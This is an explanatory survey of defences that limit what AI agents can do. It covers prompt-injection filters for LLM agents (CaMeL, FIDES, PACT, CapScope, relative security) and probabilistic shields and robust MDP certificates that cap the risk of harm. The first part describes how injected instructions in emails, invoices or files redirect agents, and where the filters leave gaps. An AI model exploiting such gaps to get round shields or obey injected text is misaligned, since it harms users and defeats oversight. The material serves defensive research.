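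The guarantee does not ensure that answers are correct. An email can cause the quarantined model to write an empty or misleading summary, and Bob will receive it. The guarantee also does not cover mistakes that the planning model makes without an attacker, or harm that the rules permit, and this last gap can be large. In Costa and colleagues' experiments, the rule for sending money checked only whether the decision to pay was trusted, and ignored the labels of the arguments. If a user asks such an agent to pay an invoice, and the quarantined model extracts the account number from it, whoever wrote the invoice chooses where the money goes. A stricter rule would block that payment, but it would also block payment of every honest invoice.

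### The price in completed tasks

Most measurements of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings (an office workspace, travel booking, banking, and Slack messaging) and a set of attacks hidden in the data the agent reads. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a simple agent without a defence. Hiding data in variables reduced this to 21, and adding the rules reduced it to zero. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded three successes against the full system, but the researchers inspected them and judged that none was a real injection. They generally excluded cases where the filter had blocked the call, where the rules allowed the action, or where the attack only changed some text. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, though some may still have had an effect.

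The next table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there is no attack, using OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model. The "data-dependent" column counts the tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. The last row weights each setting by its number of tasks.

| Setting | Tasks | Data-dependent | No defence | Rules only | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
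| Workspace | 40 | 2 | 70.0% | 48.0% | 64.5% |
| Travel | 20 | 2 | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% |
| Banking | 16 | 7 | 96.2% | 37.5% | 56.2% |
| Slack | 21 | 9 | 87.6% | 17.1% | 54.3% |
| All | 97 | 20 | 81% | 45% | 62% |

FIDES recovers almost half of the performance that would be lost under the rules alone. In banking and Slack, 56% and 57% of the tasks have a plan that works whatever the data contain, and FIDES completes about that many. Most of the remaining loss there seems to come from the limit itself, so a better model would not help much. In the workspace and travel settings, at least 90% of the tasks have such a plan, and the shortfall comes largely from the model's difficulty in handling variables. With FIDES, GPT-4o completed 41% of the travel tasks and o1 completed 68%.

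Many of the blocked banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, for example to schedule a payment or update the user's details. The agent can't distinguish these tasks from a prompt injection by where the instructions come from alone. The limit forbids untrusted text from controlling the agent, even when the user wants it to.

CaMeL faces the same problem. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss at up to 30% in the original evaluations of CaMeL and FIDES. Later tests by the developers of rival systems found larger losses for CaMeL. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks, while SecureClaw, which keeps the ordinary tool-calling loop, completed 59.

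Stronger models still complete fewer tasks under these limits. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) ran CaMeL on the 21 Slack tasks with four recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.4. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 tasks with its rules turned off and 4 to 6 with them on. Most of the failures therefore come from these particular rules, and a different set could change the result. The system the paper proposes completed 8 to 10 tasks with its own rules.

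### Attempts to recover the lost tasks

Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons with an undefended agent are unfair, because people rarely let such an agent take consequential actions without approval. They instead count the tasks an agent completes without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that must ask before every consequential action completes 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks, FIDES completes 50.1%, and their own agent, Prudentia, completes 59.1%. Prudentia uses the same label checks as FIDES, but its planning model is also given the labels and rules, so it can avoid inspecting data unnecessarily.

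Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data, which changes its label to trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. In tests with o4-mini that allowed approvals, Prudentia needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark, compared with 37 for FIDES. It completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). But endorsement makes the limit depend partly on the user's judgment. If Alice endorses an email without noticing an injection in it, the filter will treat the attacker's instructions as hers.

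*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PACT, which tracks the provenance of each argument in a tool call separately. A web page may determine the body of an email, for example, but not its recipient. FIDES can also set different rules for different arguments, but it treats everything the model writes after seeing untrusted text as untrusted. PACT instead tries to infer where each argument came from by matching it against earlier data, applying heuristics and, in unclear cases, using a language model. An agent can then read a web page and still email the user's manager, provided that the manager's address came from the user.

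On AgentDojo, PACT stopped every attack with the three strongest of five models and completed 38.1% to 46.4% of the tasks, 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security. Its formal guarantee assumes that the provenance and rules for each argument are correct. On 20 real tools, the automatic process identified provenance correctly 77.4% of the time and an argument's role 87.1% of the time. It uses the stricter label when confidence is low, but a high-confidence mistake can still let an attack through, so the worst-case guarantee doesn't fully apply to the automated version. Even with perfect provenance, an injection can still make the agent call a dangerous tool with trusted arguments, such as deleting a file the user mentioned.

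Another approach fixes the agent's rights before it reads any files. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that hand out work to sub-agents. A language model proposes which files and commands the task will need, based only on the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code checks the proposal and freezes it as an upper limit. Each sub-agent then receives only part of those rights. A sub-agent that runs tests can't edit source code, so if the test output contains an instruction to replace a security key, CapScope blocks the edit. The sub-agent that repairs the code can still edit it.

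Bouras and colleagues compared four arrangements on five small Python repairs, with 75 attacked runs for each arrangement. The agent carried out the attacker's action in 47 runs without restrictions, in 33 with a single rule set tailored to the task, and in 3 with CapScope. CapScope completed 68 repairs, compared with 72 without restrictions, but took an average of 316 seconds instead of 145. The three successful attacks stayed within the limit, using rights that were broader than the subtask needed or that the system had granted after injected text influenced the subtask's description. CapScope also doesn't protect secrets, since an agent may copy data from a file it can read to one it can write.

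Small reported losses in task success in this literature may apply only to the version of a system that was tested. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its provenance-based filter lowers task success by at most three percentage points. However, the experiments used a configuration that can restore calls after one of its checks has proposed blocking them, while the full proof covers a stricter configuration that cannot.

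### A machine-checked comparison of definitions

These systems enforce different properties, so claims about them are hard to compare. In November 2026 Dongol proposed a common criterion called relative security and applied it to 25 small example agents, with the proofs checked in the proof assistant Isabelle. The criterion compares an agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same filter, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is relatively secure if, whenever an attacker can distinguish two possible values of the user's data, some input to the reference agent would also have let the attacker distinguish them.

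An assistant that sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting violates noninterference, because what outsiders receive depends on private data. It satisfies relative security, even if an injected "send your calendar" works, because the attacker could have gotten the calendar through a genuine meeting request. If an injection also makes the assistant send a password reset code, the assistant is no longer relatively secure, because no meeting request would have revealed the code.

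Dongol's main positive result is that every plan is relatively secure if a filter revokes every tool that an injection could call, does so no later than the first untrusted read, and never restores them. The theorem assumes that each injection causes a single call and that neither secrets nor the filter's responses affect when the model obeys. It covers an attacker who sees the content and order of messages but not their timing. Revoking the tools later is not enough, because an agent that reads the attacker's email before losing its ability to send messages can send the injected message in between.

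Human approval has a similar weakness. Suppose Alice approves a reply, but her approval permits the agent's next message, whatever it contains. An injection can make the agent send private data before the reply, which uses up the approval. Requiring Alice to approve the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who can observe timing may still learn whether the private data matches the approved reply.

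Relative security is a weak standard in some respects. A filter that blocks everything satisfies it. So does an agent that reveals an entire secret through an injection, if the reference agent would answer yes or no to any single guess at that secret. This is because, for any two possible secrets, some guess tells them apart. Dongol also defines a stricter, uniform version for such cases. The framework covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injection that makes an agent delete files without revealing anything. It also requires a plan that exists before the agent reads untrusted text, which excludes agents whose model chooses every call as it goes.

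## How is a limit on the probability of harm enforced?

An attacker who finds a gap in a filter can exploit it every time, so defences against prompt injection aim for absolute limits. Disk faults and stray junctions aren't deliberate attacks, and an operator may reasonably accept a small risk from them if the agent can then do more useful work. But a limit that allows a small risk is harder to enforce than one that allows none, even when engineers know the exact probability of every outcome.

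### Three ways to write the limit

One option is to limit an average. In a constrained Markov decision process, the subject of Altman's *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, actions have several kinds of cost. The agent minimizes one of them while keeping the expected total of each of the others below a threshold.

A plan that routinely causes a small loss can have the same expected loss as one that rarely causes a disaster. Suppose one clean-up plan always loses 10 files, while another loses 10,000 files with probability 0.001 and otherwise loses none. Both have an expected loss of 10 files, so a limit on expected loss either accepts both or rejects both.

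A chance constraint instead caps the probability that the loss exceeds a chosen size. The second plan has a 0.1% chance of losing more than 100 files, so a cap of 0.05% would rule it out and still allow the first plan. But the constraint doesn't account for how far the loss exceeds that size, so the result for the second plan would be the same if it put ten million files at risk.

Conditional value at risk is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. In 100,000 runs of the second plan, we would expect about 100 to lose 10,000 files each. The worst 1,000 runs are those 100 and 900 that lose nothing, so their average loss is 1,000 files. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015) developed learning algorithms for limits on conditional value at risk and for chance constraints in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*.

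| Plan | Expected loss | Chance of losing over 100 files | Average of the worst 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always lose 10 files | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Lose 10,000 files with probability 0.001 | 10 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

A common verbal definition of conditional value at risk gives the wrong answer here. *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes it as the expected cost given that the cost is at least the value at risk, which is the smallest amount that the loss stays within at least 99% of the time. For the second plan, that amount is zero. Every run loses at least zero files, so the description gives the ordinary average of 10. A formula that works for any loss Z is

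CVaR = min over c of { c + E[max(Z − c, 0)] / 0.01 }.

For the second plan the minimum is at c = 0, which gives 10 / 0.01 = 1,000.

The choice between the three matters only when harms differ in size or can happen repeatedly. If all that matters is whether the agent ever enters an unsafe state, we can set the cost to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The expected cost is then the probability p of harm, and the average cost over the worst 1% of outcomes is p / 0.01, up to a maximum of 1, so a limit on any of the three is also a limit on p.

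### Computing the best strategy under a cap

Because a cap on the probability of harm is a special case of an expected-cost limit, linear programming can find the best strategy that respects it. *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) sets out the method for a finite horizon. The unknowns are the numbers qₜ(s, a), each the probability that the agent is in state s at step t and takes action a. Let r(s, a) be the reward, let d(s, a) be the probability that the action leads from a safe state into an unsafe one, where the run ends, and let ν be the risk budget. (The letter δ has a different meaning below.) The program is to

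maximize Σ qₜ(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ qₜ(s, a) d(s, a) ≤ ν

and, for every step t and state s′: Σₐ qₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ qₜ(s, a) P(s′ | s, a).

The last line makes the probabilities consistent from one step to the next. Once a solver has found the numbers, the agent in state s at step t picks each action a with probability proportional to qₜ(s, a).

The best strategy under a limit on risk may be to choose at random. Suppose a fast method carries a 2% risk, a slow method carries none, and the limit is 1%. The best strategy within the limit is to toss a fair coin between the two methods. For limits on long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that with K limits an agent never needs to randomize in more than K states. An operator may still object to randomizing, because a user whose task gets the fast method faces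 a 2% risk.

### Blocking actions much riskier than the safest one

Linear programming produces a complete strategy, so it doesn't help an operator whose agent gets its strategy from a language model. That operator needs a shield that keeps any strategy within the limit.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, proposed what researchers now call the δ-shield. Let v(s, a) be the lowest probability of harm that the agent can still achieve after taking action a in state s, and let v*(s) be the smallest of these values over all available actions. The shield allows action a if

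δ · v(s, a) ≤ v*(s).

With δ = 1 it allows only the safest actions, with δ = 0.5 it also allows actions up to twice as risky, and with δ = 0 it blocks nothing. The threshold is relative to the safest available action because in some states every action is dangerous, and an absolute threshold could block them all.

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield on agents that were still learning. In a small Pac-Man maze with one ghost, the agent won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In a simulated warehouse, a forklift that had to avoid other forklifts completed 71% of its runs when the shield covered the eight crossings nearest the exit, and 16% without it. In a larger Pac-Man maze with three ghosts, the shield raised the win rate only from 1% to 7%, because its ten-step lookahead was too short to keep the ghosts from surrounding the player.

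These are large improvements, but the δ-shield doesn't enforce a limit on the overall probability of harm. v(s, a) assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from then on, so a sequence of bad choices can still cause harm with high probability, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge. Assuming the worst about later choices would fix this, but it could leave the agent with no permitted action.

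An example from Heck and colleagues, restated as a three-step file migration, shows how risk accumulates. In each of the first two steps, the agent can take either a shortcut with a 10% chance of losing live files or a slower route with no risk. The third step has a 10% risk whatever the agent does. The total risk is 10% with no shortcuts, 19% with one and 27.1% with both, so a cap of 20% allows at most one shortcut.

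No value of δ produces this result. At each of the first two steps, taking the shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%. If δ is at most 0.10 / 0.19 (about 0.526), the shield allows both shortcuts and the agent can exceed the cap. If δ is higher, the shield blocks both, although taking one would stay within the cap. Whether the second shortcut should be allowed depends on whether the agent took the first, which the δ-shield doesn't track.

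A variant of the δ-shield allows any action that adds no more than a fixed amount to the lowest achievable risk. If that amount is 0.1%, the folder agent without a path check can delete 100 folders. Each deletion is within the limit, but together they carry a risk of about 9.5%.

Shields without memory remain common because they are easier to compute. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield allows an action if some continuation keeps the risk over the next h steps below a threshold. They note that it ignores the risk the agent has already taken.

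### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Giving the shield a memory solves the migration example but not the general problem. Heck and colleagues prove this with a five-state model. In a version of the model with files, a scheduler sends the agent to server A or server B with equal probability. On either server, the agent can safely delete old folders with a path check, or skip the check, which on these servers is certain to destroy live files. The five states are the start, the two servers, "files safe" and "files lost". The cap on the probability of harm is 50%.

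An agent that skips the check only on server A, or only on server B, causes harm half the time and so meets the cap. An agent that skips it on both servers always causes harm.

Suppose a shield is both safe and fully permissive, meaning that it keeps every strategy within the cap and never interferes with a strategy that already meets the cap. If the agent always skips the check, the shield has to intervene on at least one server.

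- If it intervenes on server A, it also intervenes against the agent that skips the check only there. On server A, the two agents have the same history and propose the same action, so the shield can't tell them apart.
- If it intervenes on server B, it interferes in the same way with the agent that skips the check only on server B.

Either way, the shield blocks a strategy that meets the cap, so no such shield exists.

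The argument works for any cap ν strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose the scheduler sends the agent to each server with a small probability x, the files are lost immediately with probability ν − x, and the task ends safely in all other cases. Skipping the check on one server brings the total risk to exactly ν, and skipping it on both brings it to ν + x. The problem does not arise with a cap of zero, because skipping the check on either server breaks the limit.

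More computing power doesn't help, because the shield lacks information. Whether the agent may skip the check on server A depends on what it would have done on server B, and the shield receives information only about the server the agent was sent to. The theorem wouldn't apply to a filter that had information about what the agent would do elsewhere. In principle, an operator could get this information by running the same language model on simulated versions of the other branches, but a realistic task has a vast number of branches.

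### Letting the agent declare its risks

Another way to supply the missing information is to have the agent declare it in advance. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attach a number q to each state, which is the highest probability of harm still permitted from there. It starts at the cap. With every action, the agent also declares a new level q(s′) for each possible next state s′, and the shield enforces two conditions:

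Σ P(s′ | s, a) q(s′) ≤ q

q(s′) ≥ the lowest achievable risk from s′

The new risk levels can't average more than the current one, and none can be below the lowest achievable risk. In practice, the second condition uses a slight overestimate of the lowest achievable risk so that the bound still holds.

In the server example, the agent starts with a level of 0.5. Before the scheduler picks a server, the agent can declare a level of 1 for server A and 0 for server B, and then skip the check only on A. It can also declare the reverse. It can't declare 1 for both, since the average would be 1, which is above 0.5.

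This enforces the cap because the average level never rises. An unsafe state has a level of 1, since harm has already happened there, so the probability of ending up in one can't exceed the starting level. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that any strategy in the enlarged model that depends only on the current state and level is safe, and show that the best such strategy performs nearly as well as the best safe strategy in the original model.

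This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the shield now receives more than a history and a proposed action. However, the method requires the agent to cooperate. It suits an agent that learns inside the enlarged model, but a language model that only proposes tool calls would need a way to declare risks.

### Optimistic and pessimistic shields

Without declarations, a shield has to make an assumption about the branches it can't see. Heck and colleagues define one shield for each extreme.

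The calculation behind the optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of incurred risk:

incurred risk = Σₖ Pr(k) · (v(sₖ, aₖ) − v*(sₖ))

The term in brackets is the amount by which the action at step k raised the lowest achievable risk. Pr(k) is the probability of getting from the start to this point in the run, given the agent's choices. The shield allows an action as long as the total, including that action, stays within the gap between the cap and the lowest achievable risk at the start, ν − v*(s₀). Once no riskier action fits within that gap, the shield allows only the safest actions.

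In the migration example, the gap is 20% − 10% = 10%. The first shortcut adds 9%, so the shield allows it. The second would add 0.9 × 9% = 8.1%, bringing the total to 17.1%, so the shield blocks it.

The pessimistic shield calculates risk as if the agent would have done the worst possible thing everywhere else. For the migration, the highest possible risk is 27.1%, and the agent must lower it by 7.1 percentage points, to the cap, before taking any risk. Proposing the first shortcut doesn't lower it, so the shield blocks that shortcut. Taking the slower route lowers it by 8.1 points to 19%, so the agent may then take the second shortcut.

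| Shield | First shortcut | Second, after taking the first | Second, after declining the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ-shield, δ = 0.5 | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| δ-shield, δ = 0.6 | blocked | – | blocked |
| Optimistic | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| Pessimistic | blocked | – | allowed |

The optimistic shield gives the right answers here, at least for an agent that doesn't choose at random, because the agent has no decisions left to make in any unseen branch. But the shield fails when there are two servers. Skipping the check on server A carries a risk of 0.5 × 1 = 50%, which is within the cap, and the same is true of server B. The shield therefore lets the agent skip the check on whichever server it is sent to, and the agent always destroys live files. The pessimistic shield blocks skipping on both servers, although allowing it on one would keep the risk within the cap.

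In general, the optimistic shield never interferes with a strategy that meets the cap, but it may let other strategies exceed the cap. The pessimistic shield enforces the cap on every strategy but may block harmless ones. In practice, both need only a running total, so they require little computation.

The factor Pr(k) means that any cap on the risk of a whole task can allow an action that is certain to cause harm, provided the situation in which the agent takes it is rare enough. Suppose the cap is 1%, and a particular situation comes up in one task out of 200. A strategy that always destroys live files in that situation, and never causes harm otherwise, has a total risk of 0.5% and meets the cap. A limit on the risk from the current state onwards, like the one that Brorholt and colleagues use, would normally block that action but wouldn't cap the total risk of the task.

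### Saturated shields

Many shields fall between the two extremes. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any additional strategy would make it unsafe. In the server example, one saturated shield allows the agent to skip the check on server A but not on B, and another allows it to skip the check on B but not on A. Others are mixtures that allow skipping with probability up to p on A and up to 1 − p on B.

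Neither of the first two shields is better in general, because each allows strategies that the other blocks. So someone has to decide where the agent may take risks. An operator who cares more about server B, for example, would choose the first shield.

Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists, but their general proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't provide a way to compute one. They therefore build shields that approach saturation step by step:

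1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a record of what an agent has done or tried to do, as a list of choices together with the history before each one.
3. Add the first choice to what the shield allows, and compute the highest risk that any strategy could then reach.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is within the cap, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat with the next choice.

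Every intermediate shield is safe. The order matters because allowing a useless choice early can use up risk required for a useful one later. If the logs from server A come first, the agent ends up being allowed to skip the check on A but never on B.

The offline version builds the shield from existing logs. The online version starts with no logs and updates the shield after each episode (one complete run of a task). It blocks an unfamiliar risky choice the first time, but may allow it from the next episode on.

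Updating the shield in the middle of an episode would be faster but unsafe. For example, if a scheduler sends an agent to server A and the agent proposes to skip a check there, the shield adds that choice because the probability of harm stays within the cap. Had the scheduler sent the agent to server B, the shield would have added skipping there instead. Each updated shield is safe by itself, but an agent that always skips the check would be allowed to do so on either server, which can push the overall probability of harm above the cap.

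### Experiments on four models

Heck and colleagues compared the shields on four simulated problems: a corridor with slippery floors and a pit, two drone deliveries, and a battery-powered device that has to serve requests. They ran three agents on each problem. A greedy agent pursued reward and ignored safety, a timid agent had learned to prefer safe choices, and a random agent picked any available action with equal probability. They tested each combination of problem and agent under three caps.

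The next table gives the results for the greedy agent. "Allowed" is the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged, and "harm" is the probability of reaching an unsafe state. The classical shield always kept this probability at zero. The additive δ-shield allows a fixed amount of extra risk per action.

| Problem (harm without a shield) | Cap | Classical: allowed | Additive δ-shield: harm / allowed | Offline shield: harm / allowed |
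|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor (12.5%) | 5% | 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% |
| | 10% | 2.0% | 0% / 2.0% | 10.0% / 20.2% |
| | 20% | 2.0% | 12.5% / 73.5% | 12.5% / 96.8% |
| Power management (47.9%) | 1% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 1.0% / 79.2% |
| | 5% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 5.0% / 84.8% |
| | 20% | 77.1% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 90.8% |
| Smaller drone area (24.0%) | 1% | 20.7% | 0.1% / 21.1% | 1.0% / 21.8% |
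| | 5% | 20.7% | 0.1% / 21.1% | 5.0% / 25.9% |
| | 20% | 20.7% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 65.6% |
| Larger drone area (91.2%) | 1% | 16.0% | 0% / 16.0% | 0% / 16.0% |
| | 5% | 16.0% | 0% / 16.0% | 5.0% / 25.6% |
| | 20% | 16.0% | 13.9% / 91.5% | 20.0% / 74.3% |

In power management, the δ-shield failed to enforce a cap of 1%. The greedy agent reached harm with probability 47.9%, the same as without a shield, because the δ-shield blocked almost nothing. In the larger drone area, with a cap of 20%, the same kind of shield stayed within the cap and allowed more than the offline shield did. To find out whether a δ-shield will keep a particular agent within the cap, an operator would have to calculate that agent's risk, which isn't practical for a language model.

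How much freedom an agent gains from a higher risk cap depends heavily on the problem. In the corridor, a 5% cap left the share of allowed actions at 2%, a 10% cap raised it to about 20%, and a 20% cap raised it to almost 97%. The 97% is less impressive than it looks, because the greedy agent's risk without a shield was only 12.5%. That already met the 20% cap, so a perfect shield would have blocked none of this agent's actions. In power management, accepting a 1% risk raised the share of allowed actions by only about two percentage points.

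The offline shield learned from a million steps of the agent's own behaviour. The online shield started with no such data but allowed almost as many choices in most cases. In the corridor, the online shield allowed 20.4% of choices under the 10% cap and 93.6% under the 20% cap. The largest gap for the greedy agent was in the smaller drone area with a 20% cap, where the online shield allowed 53.8% and the offline shield 65.6%.

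The greedy agent often took as much risk as the cap allowed. In eight of the twelve rows, the risk under the offline shield matched the cap to within rounding. An operator should therefore set the cap at a risk they are willing to run, because the agent may reach it.

The two extreme shields did poorly. The pessimistic shield allowed almost exactly what the classical shield did. Under a 1% cap on the probability of harm, the optimistic shield let that probability reach about 16% for the greedy agent in power management and about 78% for the random agent in the larger drone area.

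The new shields also gained little with the random agent. In the smaller drone area, the offline shield allowed 72.2% of the agent's choices even with a 20% cap, the same as the classical shield. This is probably because a random agent rarely repeats a long history, so permission for a choice after one history is seldom useful again. A version that uses only the current state allowed 81.2% of choices there while keeping the risk to 2.7%. But with the greedy agent in the corridor, this version allowed only 2% under the 10% cap, because it couldn't distinguish an agent that had already taken a risk from one that hadn't.

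Even the slowest shield handled about 700 decisions per second, far more than a language-model agent needs, and none used more than 500 megabytes of extra memory. The size of the model is a more serious limitation, since the largest had about 87,000 states and a real file system has vastly more. Jansen and colleagues handled a Pac-Man maze with roughly 10¹² safety-relevant states by analysing small pieces of it separately, but they looked only ten steps ahead.

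All these results assume that the shield's designer knows the probability of every transition. The offline shield's 1% in power management applies only to the simulated device, and a real device with different failure rates could exceed it. Some methods don't require known probabilities, but their guarantees depend on how accurate their estimates are. The shield in *ProSh* (2025), for instance, needs no model of the environment but relies on a learned estimate of the remaining risk.

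## What if the probabilities of harm are unknown?

An operator can estimate how often a path check fails by counting the failures in logs of earlier runs. The simplest way to use such estimates is to put them into the model and treat them as exact. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) warn in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best strategy can be very sensitive to the probabilities in the model, and that estimates of these probabilities are often far from accurate.

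Suppose the folder agent can delete each folder itself after a path check, or leave the job to a clean-up tool. Live files were lost in 100 of 100,000 logged deletions with the path check, and in none of 300 with the tool. The estimated risks are 0.1% and zero, so an agent that treats these estimates as exact would choose the tool. But with only 300 uses, the tool's risk could be as high as about 1% at 95% confidence, while the path check's risk is below about 0.12%. At these upper bounds, the chance of losing live files at least once in 100 deletions is 63% with the tool and 11% with the path check.

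### Nature as an opponent

A robust Markov decision process makes the same worst-case assumption at every step of a task. For each state s and action a, an uncertainty set 𝒰(s, a) contains the possible probability distributions over the next state, and the imaginary opponent called nature picks the worst one. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) proved that a single backward calculation finds the best strategy and its worst-case result.

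Iyengar's version maximizes reward, but the same calculation works for the risk of harm. Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest risk that the agent can guarantee over its next k actions. In unsafe states this is always 1. In safe states V₀(s) is 0, and

Vₖ(s) = min over a of max over p ∈ 𝒰(s, a) of Σ p(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′).

At each step the agent picks the action that carries the least risk after nature's worst reply.

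Worst-case and probabilistic limits are the two extremes of this calculation. If every uncertainty set contains one distribution, the result is the ordinary probability of harm. If every set contains all distributions over the possible outcomes, Vₖ(s) is 1 for states in the classical shield's danger region after k rounds and 0 for all other states. As data accumulate, the sets shrink, and the result moves from this 0-or-1 value towards the true probability.

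A robust calculation need not be much slower than an ordinary one. *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003) describes uncertainty sets for which the two have the same worst-case complexity.

A worst-case risk bound holds with at least the confidence level of the uncertainty set used to compute it. If a procedure for building uncertainty sets captures the true probabilities 95% of the time, the highest risk over the set is a true upper bound at least 95% of the time, because the maximum over a set can't be lower than the value for any member. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the equivalent result for rewards.

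### What it costs to let nature choose separately

The backward calculation works because the worst-case probabilities for each state and action can be chosen independently. This independence, called rectangularity, can make the result too cautious when a single unknown fact affects several steps.

Suppose a two-step file migration depends on a synchronization tool, and nobody knows whether the server runs version 1 or version 2. Version 1 has a 10% chance of losing live files in the first step and is safe in the second. Version 2 is safe in the first step and has a 10% chance of losing files in the second. The risk is 10% whichever version the server runs. But if the worst case is calculated separately for each step, it combines version 1 in the first step with version 2 in the second, and the calculated risk is 19%. A 15% cap would then rule out the migration, even though its actual risk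 is only 10%.

The calculation also leaves out the agent's ability to learn. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, one of two upload servers always works and the other always fails, but nobody knows which. An agent with many files to upload can try one server and then stay with whichever works, so it wastes at most one attempt. If the calculation assumes the worst case separately for each action and each visit, however, it treats whichever server the agent picks as failing every time, and predicts that no upload will ever succeed. Iyengar acknowledges that this assumption isn't always appropriate, especially when the true probabilities are fixed but unknown.

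Letting the probabilities vary between steps doesn't change the worst case when the same probabilities are worst at every step. If the risk per deletion is between 0.05% and 0.2%, the worst case is 0.2% for every deletion, whether or not the risk has to stay the same. In other cases, this assumption can overstate the worst-case risk but never understate it, because it only adds models to the uncertainty set.

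Dropping the assumption makes the problem much harder. Grand-Clément shows that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case for one fixed strategy can be NP-hard, so no generally fast method is known. The proof links the problem to the classic puzzle of whether a round trip through a network can visit every point exactly once. The strategy's reward can fall to a certain value only if such a trip exists.

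### A certificate from an agent's logs

In October 2026, Baheri and Wei applied robust Markov decision processes to language-model agents in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. They built a shield from ordinary logs and computed a certificate for it, an upper bound on the probability of harm that holds with a chosen confidence.

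A language-model agent can respond to anything in its transcript, and there are too many possible transcripts to list. Baheri and Wei replace the transcript with the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent has permission to write, whether it is in a protected directory, and whether it has already made an irreversible call. Four such questions give at most 16 states. The actions are types of tool call, and one of them, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the task safely.

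The certificate depends on several assumptions:

- Once the current facts and the action are fixed, nothing else in the transcript affects the probabilities of the next state.
- The environment responds in the same way whichever agent makes the call.
- HALT is always available and always safe, unless harm has already happened.
- Engineers have listed every state that each call could lead to, though they needn't know the probabilities.

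The uncertainty sets come from counting outcomes in the logs. For each state and action, Baheri and Wei fix a sample size n in advance and use exactly the first n recorded outcomes. If p̂ is the share of each outcome in that sample, the set contains every distribution p over the listed outcomes for which

Σ |p(s′) − p̂(s′)| ≤ β, where β = √( (2/n) · ln( (2ᵐ − 2) R / α ) ).

Here m is the number of listed outcomes, R is the number of state-action pairs with more than one listed outcome, and 1 − α is the confidence that all the sets contain the true probabilities at once.

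Suppose there are ten such pairs with two outcomes each, the confidence is 95%, and the agent lost live files in 0.1% of 4,000 recorded deletions. Then β is about 0.055. In the worst case, half of that shifts onto the bad outcome, which raises the risk per deletion from 0.1% to 2.8%. With 400,000 records, the worst-case risk would be about 0.37%. The margin is the same whether the recorded failure rate is 0.1% or 50%, so the method needs a lot of data to certify that a harm is rare.

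The sample size n has to be fixed in advance because the number of records can otherwise depend on the outcomes they contain. For example, an agent might stop using a tool after its first failure. Standard confidence bounds for a fixed sample size don't cover that case. If the logs hold fewer than n records for a pair, the method allows every distribution over the listed outcomes, so missing data can make the certificate looser but not false.

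### One bound for every agent

The shield lists the permitted actions in each state. To compute the certificate, Baheri and Wei use nearly the same backward calculation as before, except that the agent is now on nature's side:

Vₖ(s) = max over permitted a of max over p ∈ 𝒰(s, a) of Σ p(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′).

The agent might be any language model, possibly under an attacker's control, so the calculation assumes that it always picks the most dangerous permitted action. Baheri and Wei prove that, with confidence 1 − α over the logs, the probability of harm within T actions from the starting state s₀ is at most V_T(s₀), whatever strategy the agent follows behind the shield. This includes strategies that use the whole transcript or choose at random. An operator can therefore replace the language model without computing a new certificate, provided that the tools, permissions and environment stay the same.

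The certificate is worst-case over strategies and over the models that the data leave possible, but it still allows a small probability of harm.

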